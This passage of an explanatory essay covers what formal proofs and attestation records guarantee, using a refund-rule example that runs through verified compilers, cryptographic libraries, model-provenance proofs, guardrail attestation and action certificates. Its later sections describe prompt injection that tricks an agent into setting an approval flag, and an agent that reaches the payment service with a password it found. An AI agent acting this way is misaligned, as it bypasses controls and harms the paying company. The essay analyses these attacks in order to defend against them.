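  unfold Valid at v
  omega
```

In words, no valid unapproved refund above 500 gets through. But no valid amount is above 500, so the theorem is vacuously true, meaning it covers no refunds. The command `exfalso` changes the goal to finding a contradiction in the conditions, and `omega` finds one. The proof never uses the definition of `allowed`, so it would also work for a function that approves everything. If a partner company later sends refund orders without using the web form, the software could pay 600 without approval.

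A record for this theorem would pass all of the bank's checks. The list of axioms shows invented axioms, like those CryptoProver's agent wrote, but not an impossible condition, which is part of the theorem's statement. Comparator would also accept the proof if the bank had copied the condition `Valid` into its own challenge file.

The bank can detect the problem by asking the company to prove that at least one amount meets both conditions, which it can't do. The bank can also replace `allowed` with a function that always returns yes and rerun the checker. If the proof still passes, the theorem places no restriction on the function.

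The original refund theorem has conditions that real refunds can meet, but it sets no limit on totals, so a customer can collect 4,900 in ten unapproved refunds of 490. The rule can close this gap only if the function knows how much the customer has already received:

```
def allowed (paid amount : Nat) (approved : Bool) : Bool :=
  paid + amount ≤ 500 || approved
```

The matching theorem is that any series of unapproved refunds to one customer adds up to at most 500. The proof follows the total step by step. It starts at 0, and the function allows an unapproved refund only if the new total is at most 500. After a first refund of 490, the function refuses a second refund of 490 because the total would be 980.

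The new theorem holds only if `paid` is up to date. If two servers handle requests from the same customer at the same moment, each may read a total of 0 from the database and pay 490. The customer then has 980, although each server followed the rule. A customer with two accounts also gets two allowances, unless the company recognises that both accounts belong to one person.

Reviewing the specification is harder than checking it for mistakes, because the reader also has to think of what it omits. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article about startups that verify software, that designers cannot anticipate everything that goes wrong once people start using an application.

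### Bugs beside the verified code

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three verified systems for keeping data consistent across machines. They read the code, looked for assumptions the proofs relied on, and tested whether those assumptions held. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients.

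Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the layer that connects the verified core to the operating system, where programs read messages from the network and write data to disk. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools. The researchers found none in the verified protocols. Since most of the bugs were in the small connecting layer, they built a testing toolkit for it, which could detect 13 of the 16 automatically.

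libcrux failed at the same boundary. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) recounts that Filippo Valsorda reported in November 2025 that the library's code for ML-DSA, a signature scheme, produced different keys on different computers from the same starting value. ML-DSA uses the hash function SHA-3, which includes an operation that some Arm processors perform in a single instruction. For processors without that instruction, libcrux used an unverified substitute function that passed incorrect arguments. On those machines, SHA-3 gave wrong results, and so the signatures were wrong too.

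A record about the source code would have passed verification on both kinds of computer, because both started from the same source files. A record with a complete list of dependencies would at least have helped afterwards, because a bank could have searched its records for `libcrux-intrinsics`, the internal package named in the security advisory.

Symbolic Software then reported five more defects in Cryspen's libraries:

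| Where | Defect | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| `hpke-rs`, message encryption | No check for a shared secret of all zeros | An attacker can force a predictable key |
| `hpke-rs`, message counter | The counter has only 32 bits | After about 4.3 billion messages it restarts at zero, which can expose the messages |
| libcrux, ECDSA signatures | Every valid signature has a second valid form | Systems that identify a transaction by its signature can be confused |
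| libcrux, Ed25519 keys | The code fixes five bits of the seed too early | 2^251 possible seeds instead of 2^256, still far too many to guess |
| `libcrux-psq`, decryption | A wrapper stops the program when decryption fails | One malformed message crashes the process |

The counter restarts silently only in release builds, like the overflowing sum in the refund rule with a fee. In the last defect, the verified decryption function correctly returned an error for a bad message, but the unverified wrapper around it treated the error as fatal and crashed. A developer had commented out the line that would have passed the error on. A record about the decryption function would verify both before and after the crash. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen closed the fixes that Symbolic Software had proposed for the earlier defects, then merged the same changes itself four days later.

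A bug can also lie in the code beneath the verified program. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing the verified compression library that de Moura had praised. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. The fault was in the Lean runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program contains. A theorem about a Lean function doesn't cover the runtime, which the refund program would also contain if the company compiled `allowed` directly.

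Code can also leak a secret key through a side channel, such as the time a computation takes, even when every output is correct. In late 2023, researchers found a timing weakness of this kind in the reference code for Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM. A theorem that the code computes the right values would have remained true. For this reason, *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, a LessWrong post by a supporter of formal verification, recommends verification as one layer of defence among several. According to the post, a proof closes the gap between the specification and the code but not the gap between the world and the specification.

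### Fewer bugs inside the proved part

The evidence also favours proofs, once it is clear where they apply. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, compared ordinary compilers with CompCert, the compiler that has a correctness theorem. Their tool, Csmith, worked as follows:

1. It generated a random C program with no undefined behaviour, so the program had only one correct result.
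2. Several compilers translated the program, and the researchers ran all the resulting binaries.
3. If one binary gave a different answer from the others, its compiler probably had a bug.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to more than 325 bug reports. Every compiler tested crashed or produced wrong code at least once. In CompCert, testing found wrong results that came from parts without a proof, such as the stage that read the C source. After those parts were repaired, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no wrong code from the development version. Leroy's proof covered CompCert's optimisation stages, where the other compilers had many bugs.

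This is strong evidence, although the comparison is not quite even, because CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM and so has fewer places for a bug. Random programs also resemble each other in ways that real programs do not. Still, Yang and colleagues and Fonseca and colleagues studied very different software, and both groups found the bugs outside the proved part. A company with verified code gets more from testing the parsers, wrappers and storage code around it than from testing the verified function again.

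Tom's Hardware called seL4 and CompCert "bulletproof" for the inputs they control. Csmith's results support that description for CompCert's proved stages, but not for the whole 2011 compiler.

### Headlines wider than the theorem

Reports about DeepMind's proof for Signal also went further than its theorems. Tom's Hardware concluded that "Signal is safe". UA.News' *Google DeepMind verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays an Ars Technica article, states that the work covered only parts of the protocol, not the rest of the mobile app, and that the researchers found no new vulnerabilities in the parts they examined. Someone who steals an unlocked phone can still read its messages, whatever the proof establishes about encryption in transit.

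A correct record for the proof would have verified before and after the headline appeared, because the record does not depend on how a newspaper describes the proof. To find out what "safe" means, a reader has to look at the theorem in the record's specification field.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which try to crash a library function. It turned each test into a formal specification and proved that the function cannot fail in this way under stated conditions. Rocq checked the proofs, which came to about 180 million lines.

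The proofs cover 239 entry points, about two per library. A decompressor that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy a theorem that only rules out crashes. The proofs also concern single-threaded RISC-V programs running in a model of Linux, so a record of them would not match the x86 and Arm binaries that most people run. According to RBC-Ukraine, Anthropic stresses that the guarantees extend only to the properties, inputs and assumptions in each proof.

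Within those limits, the project found bugs that testing had missed for years. One bug in an image decoder could be triggered only with an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, conditions that a fuzzer rarely tries. Another let an attacker bypass a restriction on which files a program may load.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but observes that people mean many different things by "formally verified". The phrase alone gives him little confidence in a system.

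### When AI writes the specification too

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models suit proof writing because the checker rejects any invalid proof. He expected the difficulty to move to writing the specification and making sure the proved properties are the ones people care about. The kernel bugs of summer 2026 showed that the checker is less dependable than he assumed, but his expectation about specifications has held up better.

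Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an example from Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. He asked a model to formalise a software package in Lean, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and consider this an excellent way to find them, but they think such a run doesn't yet show whether the code is correct.

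In the refund example, suppose the function contains the mistaken limit of 900, and the company asks an AI system to specify and verify it. The system reads the code, writes the theorem that no unapproved refund above 900 gets through, and proves it. The kernel accepts the proof, and every digest in the record matches. To catch the mistake, someone has to derive the specification from the company's refund policy instead of from the code. The bank's challenge file serves this purpose because the bank wrote it without looking at the company's program.

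According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein warn that developers may gain a false sense of security when AI automates specifications. Andronick and Klein worked on the proof of seL4 and now run the company Proofcraft. In the same article, Will Wilson, head of the testing company Antithesis, warns that a mathematical proof does not protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found further faults in the verified code.

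Antithesis sells testing, which gives Wilson a reason to stress what proofs miss. His account agrees with the findings of Fonseca and colleagues, but his article doesn't describe the faults, so it is unclear whether they were in proved code or outside it. Hillel Wayne, who has long taught formal methods, takes a more balanced position in a post for Antithesis (2026), his new employer. He describes testing and proof as different trade-offs and rejects the idea that testing is a primitive stage on the way to proof.

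### Putting the limits beside the theorem

Some teams publish the limits of their proofs together with the results. In *VEIL*, a guide for auditors, Dalal, Hemo and colleagues present the formal proofs for a protocol that adds zero knowledge to other cryptographic proof systems. They state near the top that there is no formal guarantee that the Lean statements match the VEIL paper or any implementation, and that people have to check this. AI models wrote most of the formalisation under human supervision.

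The guide shows each definition and theorem from the paper beside its Lean version, labels cryptographic assumptions separately, and explains how to read the model of a cheating participant. The protocol uses random challenges, and cheating is easier for a participant who knows a challenge in advance. In the Lean code, each of the cheater's replies is a function of the challenges the cheater has already seen. If a definition gave one of these functions too few inputs, the theorem would cover only a weaker cheater. An auditor can check for this by comparing the inputs with the order of messages in the paper.

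Finally, the guide gives commands for building the proofs and replaying them through the kernel, which can't replace that comparison.

*Formally Verified Security for PQ-DAS / leanDA*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, opens with a disclaimer that the Lean code concerns an abstract scheme and does not prove the security of any production implementation. In the scheme, computers on a blockchain network download small samples of a large block of data to confirm that somebody has published it. The publisher encodes the data with redundancy. A random test that needs little computation then checks the encoding, and wrongly encoded data passes with probability at most δ.

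A list at the end names what the proof omits. It doesn't cover the step from this scheme to the full sampling system, the security of any particular version of the random test, or the inner workings of the hash function and the proof system. The post also gives the strength of the guarantee as a number. For an attacker who makes Q hash queries, the largest term in the bound is roughly the square root of Q·δ. With Q = 2^64 and δ = 2^−136, this gives:

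```
√(2^64 · 2^−136) = √(2^−72) = 2^−36
```

The proof shows that the chance of a successful attack is at most about 1 in 70 billion, while the heuristic estimate is 1 in 2^136. Someone who read only "formally verified" might assume the heuristic figure. The gap may come from the method of proof, but a follow-up in the same thread constructs an artificial hash function for which part of the gap is real. Improving that part of the bound would therefore need stronger assumptions than the proof uses.

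Stronger assumptions again risk making a theorem empty. The proof would have been easier if it had assumed that the data could always be recovered from the scheme's commitments, which are short strings that fix the data. According to the post, with the usual hash-based commitments this would require a kind of short proof that researchers have shown to be impossible. The easier theorem would have been true, but it would not have applied to the systems people want to build.

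In *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code*, Morse and Kozsik (2026) prove what happens when an assumption fails. Their programs run on computers that an attacker may control. Each program repeatedly computes a checksum of its own code while rewriting some of its instructions, and measures how long this takes. Tampering should change the checksum or slow the program down.

Morse and Kozsik's main theorem is that any attacker who gets a modified protected byte to run will eventually trigger an alarm, possibly after the byte has run. The theorem depends on eleven conditions, including that the clock gives the true time and that any modification changes the checksum. All facts about processors and operating systems enter the model as explicit assumptions. For each condition, they construct a system and an attacker that satisfy the other ten, and the attacker succeeds. A reader can look up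 which condition a given attacker breaks. For example, someone who controls the operating-system kernel can falsify the clock, and a device with direct access to memory can change the code without using the processor.

These examples don't show that all eleven conditions can hold at once. If they can't, the main theorem is vacuous, so an auditor should also ask for one system that satisfies them all.

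Morse and Kozsik's theorem covers a model, and the evidence for the x86 programs they built comes from measurements and tests. They registered the Lean proofs with Palomar and say that their method is not equivalent to cryptographic attestation. While formalising the statements, they found and corrected errors in the first version of their paper.

The refund record has no field for such limits, but the laboratory could define one. There it might list the assumptions that requests arrive one at a time and that `paid` is up to date, and state that the proof does not cover the message parser, the Lean runtime or the program's timing. The signature would then cover these limits as well as the verdict, so the company could not remove them without invalidating the signature.

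## What does such a record say about an AI system's rules, model or actions?

Suppose the company now hands its refunds to an AI agent, a language model that reads customers' messages and can call other software, including the payment service. A record about such a system can concern the rules the agent must follow, the model that writes its replies, or a single action, such as one refund. A valid record for one of these does not verify the other two. Proving the refund rule, for instance, gives the bank no evidence about which model is replying to customers.

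### From a written policy to formal rules

Most company policies exist only as prose, so someone has to translate them before a proof checker can do anything. Rashie (2026), in *Type-Checked Compliance*, proposes a system for financial firms, the Lean-Agent Protocol, that automates this. It works in four steps:

1. A compliance officer writes a rule in English, such as "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital."
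2. Aristotle, an AI system for writing Lean proofs, translates the sentence into Lean, and Lean compiles the result.
3. When a trading agent tries to place an order, another program intercepts it and writes the Lean statement that this order satisfies every rule.
4. The order goes to the market only if Lean proves the statement.

The officer's sentence has at least two readings, and Lean accepts a translation of either. If "available daily capital" means the amount at the start of the day, a firm with 1,000,000 can place ten orders of 100,000 and spend it all. If it means the amount left, the largest permitted order falls from 100,000 to 90,000, then 81,000 and so on, and after ten such orders the firm still has about 35% of its capital.

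Rashie treats the translation as the system's main weak point. An attacker could hide text in a document that leads Aristotle to translate a forbidden action into a permitted symbol, and the kernel would then accept the proof. As a defence, Rashie proposes a fixed table that links each business term to one Lean symbol. The design also runs everything in a sandbox, which Rashie argues would contain a malicious proof. The sandbox protects the firm's computers, but trades are meant to leave it, so a wrongly approved trade still goes through.

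The paper promises "cryptographic-level compliance certainty" at about 5 microseconds per check. That figure is the average time the Lean model of Amazon's Cedar takes to evaluate one test input. Those tests run a compiled program and don't check a proof, so the figure does not show how fast the protocol would be. Translation errors would be measured only in a trial phase, by comparing Lean's decisions with those of human reviewers.

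Amazon sells a similar translation step in Bedrock, its service for building AI applications. The software drafts variables and if-then rules from a policy document and gives the result two scores between 0 and 1. The coverage score estimates how much of the document the rules capture, and the accuracy score how faithfully they reflect the text. These scores help a reviewer, but rules drafted from a fifty-sentence policy could score well on coverage even if they omitted the only sentence about refunds.

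### Contradictory rules

Rules from different departments can contradict each other. Suppose one document lets the agent pay any refund up to 500, and another holds back every refund of 400 or more for review. A translator might write them as axioms, with `¬` for "not":

```
axiom MayPay : Nat → Prop
axiom small_refunds : ∀ amount, amount ≤ 500 → MayPay amount
axiom review_first  : ∀ amount, amount ≥ 400 → ¬ MayPay amount
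```

Lean compiles these lines without errors, but for a refund of 450 the axioms imply both that the agent may pay and that it may not. Every statement follows from a contradiction, including `MayPay 90000`, so a gate that requires a proof would let any refund through even though the kernel was working correctly.

To prove that a set of rules is consistent, an engineer writes a concrete definition of `MayPay` and proves that it satisfies every rule. No definition can satisfy these two rules, because they disagree about every amount from 400 to 500. It is safer to write the policy as a function from the start, like `allowed`, and state the documents' requirements as theorems. A function gives one answer for each input, so if the requirements conflict, at least one of the theorems can't be proved. Amazon's checker instead reports a result as "impossible" when the rules that apply to it conflict.

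Consistency is a modest property. A policy that refuses every refund is consistent, and so is one that pays 900 without approval.

### Rules and the code that enforces them

A proof that the rules are consistent also doesn't show that the software follows them. The *formal verification* page in the documentation of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, states that the project's checks do not verify the full TypeScript implementation. The project checks models of its security rules by exploring every state of a finite system, and many of the checks come with a deliberately broken model that should fail. The page also warns that the repository with the models is currently unreachable, so outsiders can't repeat the checks.

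Nucleus, a security kernel for AI agents, has proofs closer to the running code. Coproduct's *Verified Claims* lists nine properties of it, each with a paragraph headed "What it does NOT prove". Several of these properties concern labels that Nucleus attaches to data. For example, if an agent combines a web page labelled "adversarial" with any other data, the result is also labelled "adversarial". Lean theorems prove this for the label rules, but according to the list, they don't prove that the data was labelled correctly.

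In Nucleus, a function that writes a file or runs a command requires a token that only the policy check can create. The Rust compiler rejects code that tries to make its own token, so nobody can skip the check that way. This doesn't guarantee that the check makes the right decision. For that, Coproduct relies on 33 unit tests and on Kani, a tool that checks Rust code exhaustively within set bounds.

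The ninth entry reports a negative result. Nucleus converts a GitHub build's identity into an identifier with a restricted set of characters and replaces forbidden characters with hyphens, so the branches `a/b` and `a-b` get the same identifier. This does no harm in Nucleus, which bases its access decisions on the original identity. But if an attestation record gave only the converted identifier as its issuer, a verifier could mistake one build for another.

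### No other route to the payment

No theorem about `allowed` can show that every refund passes through it. This condition, called complete mediation, depends on everything around the function. Coproduct counts 146 places in two of Nucleus's packages where the code writes files, starts programs or contacts web servers directly, without the verified layer. These calls still get a simpler permission check, but a bug in the surrounding code could cause an action that no policy gate checks. Nucleus also has a method, `effects()`, that returns a weaker version of the protected operations, and a developer who finds it first may use it by mistake. These gaps don't affect the validity of the nine proofs or of any record of them.

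In the refund example, suppose the agent can run commands on the server and finds the payment service's password in a settings file. It can then order a refund of 600 without calling `allowed`. The company can prevent this by giving the password only to the refund program.

The bank can enforce the condition by refusing any refund order that doesn't arrive over a connection secured with the key in the server's attestation report. Every refund from that account then has to come from the proved program, whatever else the agent can do. The bank controls only that account, though, so the agent could still issue vouchers or pay from an account elsewhere.

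### Who sets the "approved" flag?

The refund theorem also doesn't cover whether the function's inputs are accurate. Suppose a customer falsely writes, "Your manager approved this yesterday," and asks for 600. Based on that message, the model calls `allowed` with the amount 600 and `approved` set to true. The function allows the refund, as it should for an approved one, and the customer receives the money even though the theorem is still true and every digest still matches.

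The company can fix this by taking the flag away from the model. A manager signs the refund order, and the program works out the flag from the signature:

```
def mayPay (order : Order) (sig : Signature) : Bool :=
  allowed order.amount (verify managerKey order sig)
```

Without the manager's secret key, the agent can't feasibly produce a `sig` that verifies. Each order needs a unique number, and the program has to reject numbers it has already paid, or the agent could use one approval many times. The payment service also has to receive the same `order` that the function checked, or the agent could have 450 checked and 4,500 paid. The approval still depends on the manager reading each request, since signing one unread also produces a valid signature.

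Labels like those in Nucleus address the same problem more generally. If the customer's message is labeled adversarial, so is anything the model derives from it, and a function that requires trusted input rejects it. A developer can raise data to "trusted" only after human review or a deterministic check; cleaning up the text is not enough. The protection depends on how the developer who connects the mailbox labels incoming mail. If they label it as trusted, the customer's sentence can set the flag without violating any theorem about labels.

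### Which model wrote the reply

The bank may also want to know which model the agent uses, perhaps because it tested and approved a particular one. The developer could switch to a cheaper model without telling anyone. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a research prototype that Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each reply. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the reply can use the proof to check that the committed model produced that reply, and the weights stay secret.

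The team tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters, of which roughly 17 billion are active for each token (a word or part of a word). Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports these costs:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, valid for about 16 million requests |
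| Creating proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor with 24 CPU cores |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Overhead compared with ordinary serving | About 72 times the GPU time, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

At that speed, one request takes about nine seconds of proving, and a single processor would need more than four years to use up one commitment. Proving therefore takes far more processor time than the setup. It is still much faster than with VerInf, an earlier system, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Anthropic's report as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

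The proof covers a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always chooses the highest-scoring token. Commercial services usually calculate with rounded decimals and choose tokens partly at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers scored 192 replies from ordinary serving, and none matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position. Even if the two versions agreed on 99% of tokens, a 500-token reply would match throughout less than 1% of the time.

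A provider therefore has to serve the whole-number version or use a looser test that allows some deviations. The looser test weakens the guarantee because the provider could have chosen the token itself at each allowed deviation. FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens, doesn't hide the model's architecture, and works only for mixture-of-experts models, which activate part of the network for each token. Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights.

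In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to remove the largest of these restrictions by proving replies from ordinary serving software, with random sampling. The single-author preprint reports 696 Lean declarations without a `sorry`, but lists part of the zero-knowledge argument for its main proof method as open. Its live test, on a 30-billion-parameter model, used public weights. The results need independent checking before a provider with secret weights could rely on them.

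### What Lean covers in FlashProve

The FlashProve team proved in Lean that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Completeness means an honest provider can always produce a valid proof, and soundness means a dishonest one can't feasibly produce a valid proof of a false statement. The repository contains a verifier written in Lean, which accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers, and a faster one in C++ for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, but this is again differential testing and doesn't give the C++ program a formal guarantee.

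According to Help Net Security, the team warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match. Someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them by hand, and the team provides a visual tool for this. A cautious customer could run the C++ verifier on all replies and the slow Lean verifier on disputed ones.

The program that creates the proofs has not been formally verified, which matters more to the provider than to the customer. If the program has a bug, the faulty proofs should fail the customer's check, since soundness holds whatever software the provider runs. But zero knowledge depends on the program adding randomness as the protocol prescribes, and a mistake there could expose the weights. *Sable* (2026) describes a competing system whose proofs are not zero-knowledge, and estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights.

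### Why a proved reply can still be a bad one

FlashProve's commitment identifies a model the way a digest identifies a file. If a customer's false story about the manager leads the refund agent to write an order for 600, the proof will show that the committed model wrote it. A model trained by its developer to cheat customers could produce equally valid proofs.

Evidence about behaviour must come from elsewhere, such as tests by an independent laboratory. The commitment can link those tests to the provider's proofs. The laboratory tests a model with commitment c and signs a report that names c, and the proofs show that the replies came from the model with that commitment. Infobae lists this among the uses Anthropic suggests, along with detecting a compromised server and helping regulators who allow only approved models. The test report covers only the prompts the laboratory tried, and the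 agent may receive others.

Trusted hardware can provide the same link with less computation, because a server can measure the weights it loads, but the customer again has to trust the chip maker. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists both approaches. Ticong notes that the FlashProve repository is self-described as an unmaintained research artefact, and that Anthropic has not so far announced any use of it in its own services.

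### Proving that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is software that screens what an AI system receives or produces. Customers usually have only the developer's word that one is running. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, replace that word with a hardware report:

1. The developer puts a public guardrail into a wrapper program and starts it in a trusted execution environment, which measures it.
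2. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent, which the measurement does not cover.
3. For each message, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and hashes the message together with the reply.
4. The hardware signs a report with that hash and the wrapper's measurement, and the customer checks it as in any remote attestation.

The researchers tried this with OpenClaw agents on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Running inside the enclaves slowed replies and screening by 25% to 38%. Each report took another tenth of a second to create and about 5 milliseconds to check. The server cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a typical ordinary server that could run the agent. They also altered the guardrail's code, the reports and the replies in 210 trials, and the check caught every change.

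The guardrail itself was much less reliable. Llama Guard 3, a model that flags unsafe text, found only 54% of the unsafe examples in the test, so a customer could hold a valid report for a reply that the guardrail wrongly passed. A dishonest developer can also look for such errors deliberately. The guardrail has to be public for the method to work, so the developer can privately try different phrasings until one gets through. Jin and colleagues write that nobody should advertise their method as proof of safety.

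The hardware in their setup also didn't measure the guardrail model, because the wrapper sent the text to Llama Guard through an outside service, OpenRouter. The report shows that the wrapper made the request, but the customer has to trust OpenRouter to have used the right model, which is the problem FlashProve addresses. The private agent may also be able to bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the environment, so the researchers suggest limiting developers to text instructions.

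### A certificate for one refund

The refund theorem covers every possible refund in advance. A certificate can instead accompany each action and show that this one action obeyed the rule. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes a way of producing such certificates that doesn't require access to the agent's code. An engineer turns the rule into arithmetic in which 0 stands for true and any positive number for false:

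- "a equals b" becomes (a − b)², which is 0 only if they are equal.
- "P and Q" becomes P + Q, which is 0 only if both are 0.
- "P or Q" becomes P × Q, which is 0 if either is 0.
- A comparison such as "at most 500" becomes 0 if it holds and 1 if it doesn't.

The refund rule, "at most 500 or approved", is then the product of the comparison and (approved − 1)²:

| Amount | Approved | Value | Does the refund obey the rule? |
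|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 | Yes |
| 600 | 1 | 1 × 0 = 0 | Yes |
| 600 | 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | No |

The agent's side then creates a short cryptographic proof that the value is 0. The certificate contains this proof, the action, the public data, an identifier for the rule and its compiler version, the key for checking the proof and a digest of the proof system's settings. The bank checks the proof and refuses the refund if the check fails. It doesn't need to trust the agent or repeat the calculation.

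The proof establishes that some private data exist that make the value 0. If `approved` is part of the private data, the agent can set it to 1 and get a valid certificate for any refund amount. The rule therefore has to require something the agent can't make up, such as a manager's signature on the order. The signature can stay private, but the manager's public key has to be among the data that the bank sees.

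For a rule this small, the bank could compare the two numbers itself. Certificates make more sense if the rule depends on a long calculation or on data the company wants to hide. Gabbay gives no benchmarks and leaves the compiler for future work. Gabbay states that a certificate doesn't show that the policy is wise, that the compiler has no bugs or that anyone chose the proof system's settings properly.

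### Signed receipts for actions

A signed receipt is a simpler record that contains no proof about the decision. Clawdstrike, an open-source policy engine for AI agents, has guards that block access to certain files, limit which servers an agent may contact and look for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text an agent reads). According to its package page, Clawdstrike signs records of its decisions, the policies and the evidence. If a guard is faulty, Clawdstrike signs its wrong decisions too.

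Clawdstrike's policy files can inherit rules from other files, so a receipt must include the digest of the fully expanded rules, as with the regional office's refund file.

The IETF draft *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026) proposes a common format. Each receipt includes the public key for checking it, but the draft warns that a verifier must obtain the issuer's key separately. Verifiers must also reject receipts with unknown top-level fields. This keeps verifiers from interpreting the same receipt differently, but it means a company can't add a top-level field for the limits of its policy check without a new version of the format.

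*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) defines a larger record for each action, containing a standardized description of the action, receipts from the running system, receipts for human approvals, material for replaying the action, and digests or attestations. Separate approval receipts suit the refund case because an auditor can look for the manager's receipt without relying on the agent's account of the approval. Despite the title, the definition does not require a machine-checked proof that the action obeyed the policy.

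With either kind of record, an auditor who sees only receipts learns nothing about actions that produced none. The bank can avoid this gap for refunds by paying them only when there is a valid receipt or certificate.

### Can a proof cover an AI system in the world?

The refund theorem concerns a small gate around the agent, but some researchers want guarantees about what an AI system does to the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out this programme, which has three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of harm.

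For refunds, the specification might be that the company expects to lose at most 6,000 a month to refunds that managers should have rejected. The world model would have to describe customers, fraudsters and managers. If it assumes 1,000 requests a month for 600 each, and that managers wrongly approve at most 1% of them, the expected loss is at most 10 refunds, or 6,000, a month. A proof checker can confirm this arithmetic.

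Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, so it applies to a physical system only as far as the model of that system is accurate. In his view, the dangers that worry people most, such as an engineered virus, involve more biology than anybody can model, and nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely enough. He also doubted that AI progress would remove these obstacles soon.

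Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, stressed in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the term covers a family of approaches, which differ in how much they try to guarantee. This answers critics who think the programme needs a perfect model of the world. Engineers certify aircraft with imperfect models, safety margins and monitoring. But aircraft fly under physical laws that engineers have measured for a century, while fraudsters change their methods when a rule changes.

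Proofs now take much less labour, as the work on Signal and on the 123 open-source libraries showed, so the labour of proving is a weaker objection than it was in 2024. The models that proofs rely on have not improved in the same way. The attacks on VRASED and a similar design succeeded partly because the models left out some of an attacker's abilities, even though VRASED is a small, precisely specified design for simple microcontrollers. Dickson's main objection therefore still stands for claims about people or biology, but it has little force against the theorem about `allowed`, whose inputs and outputs are all data.

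An attestation record can help with the world model to a limited extent. The company can write the 1% assumption into a file and include the file's digest in the record, so that everyone knows which assumption the limit of 6,000 depends on. If an audit then finds that managers wrongly approve 3% of requests, the expected loss is 18,000 a month, even though the proof is still correct and the digest still matches.
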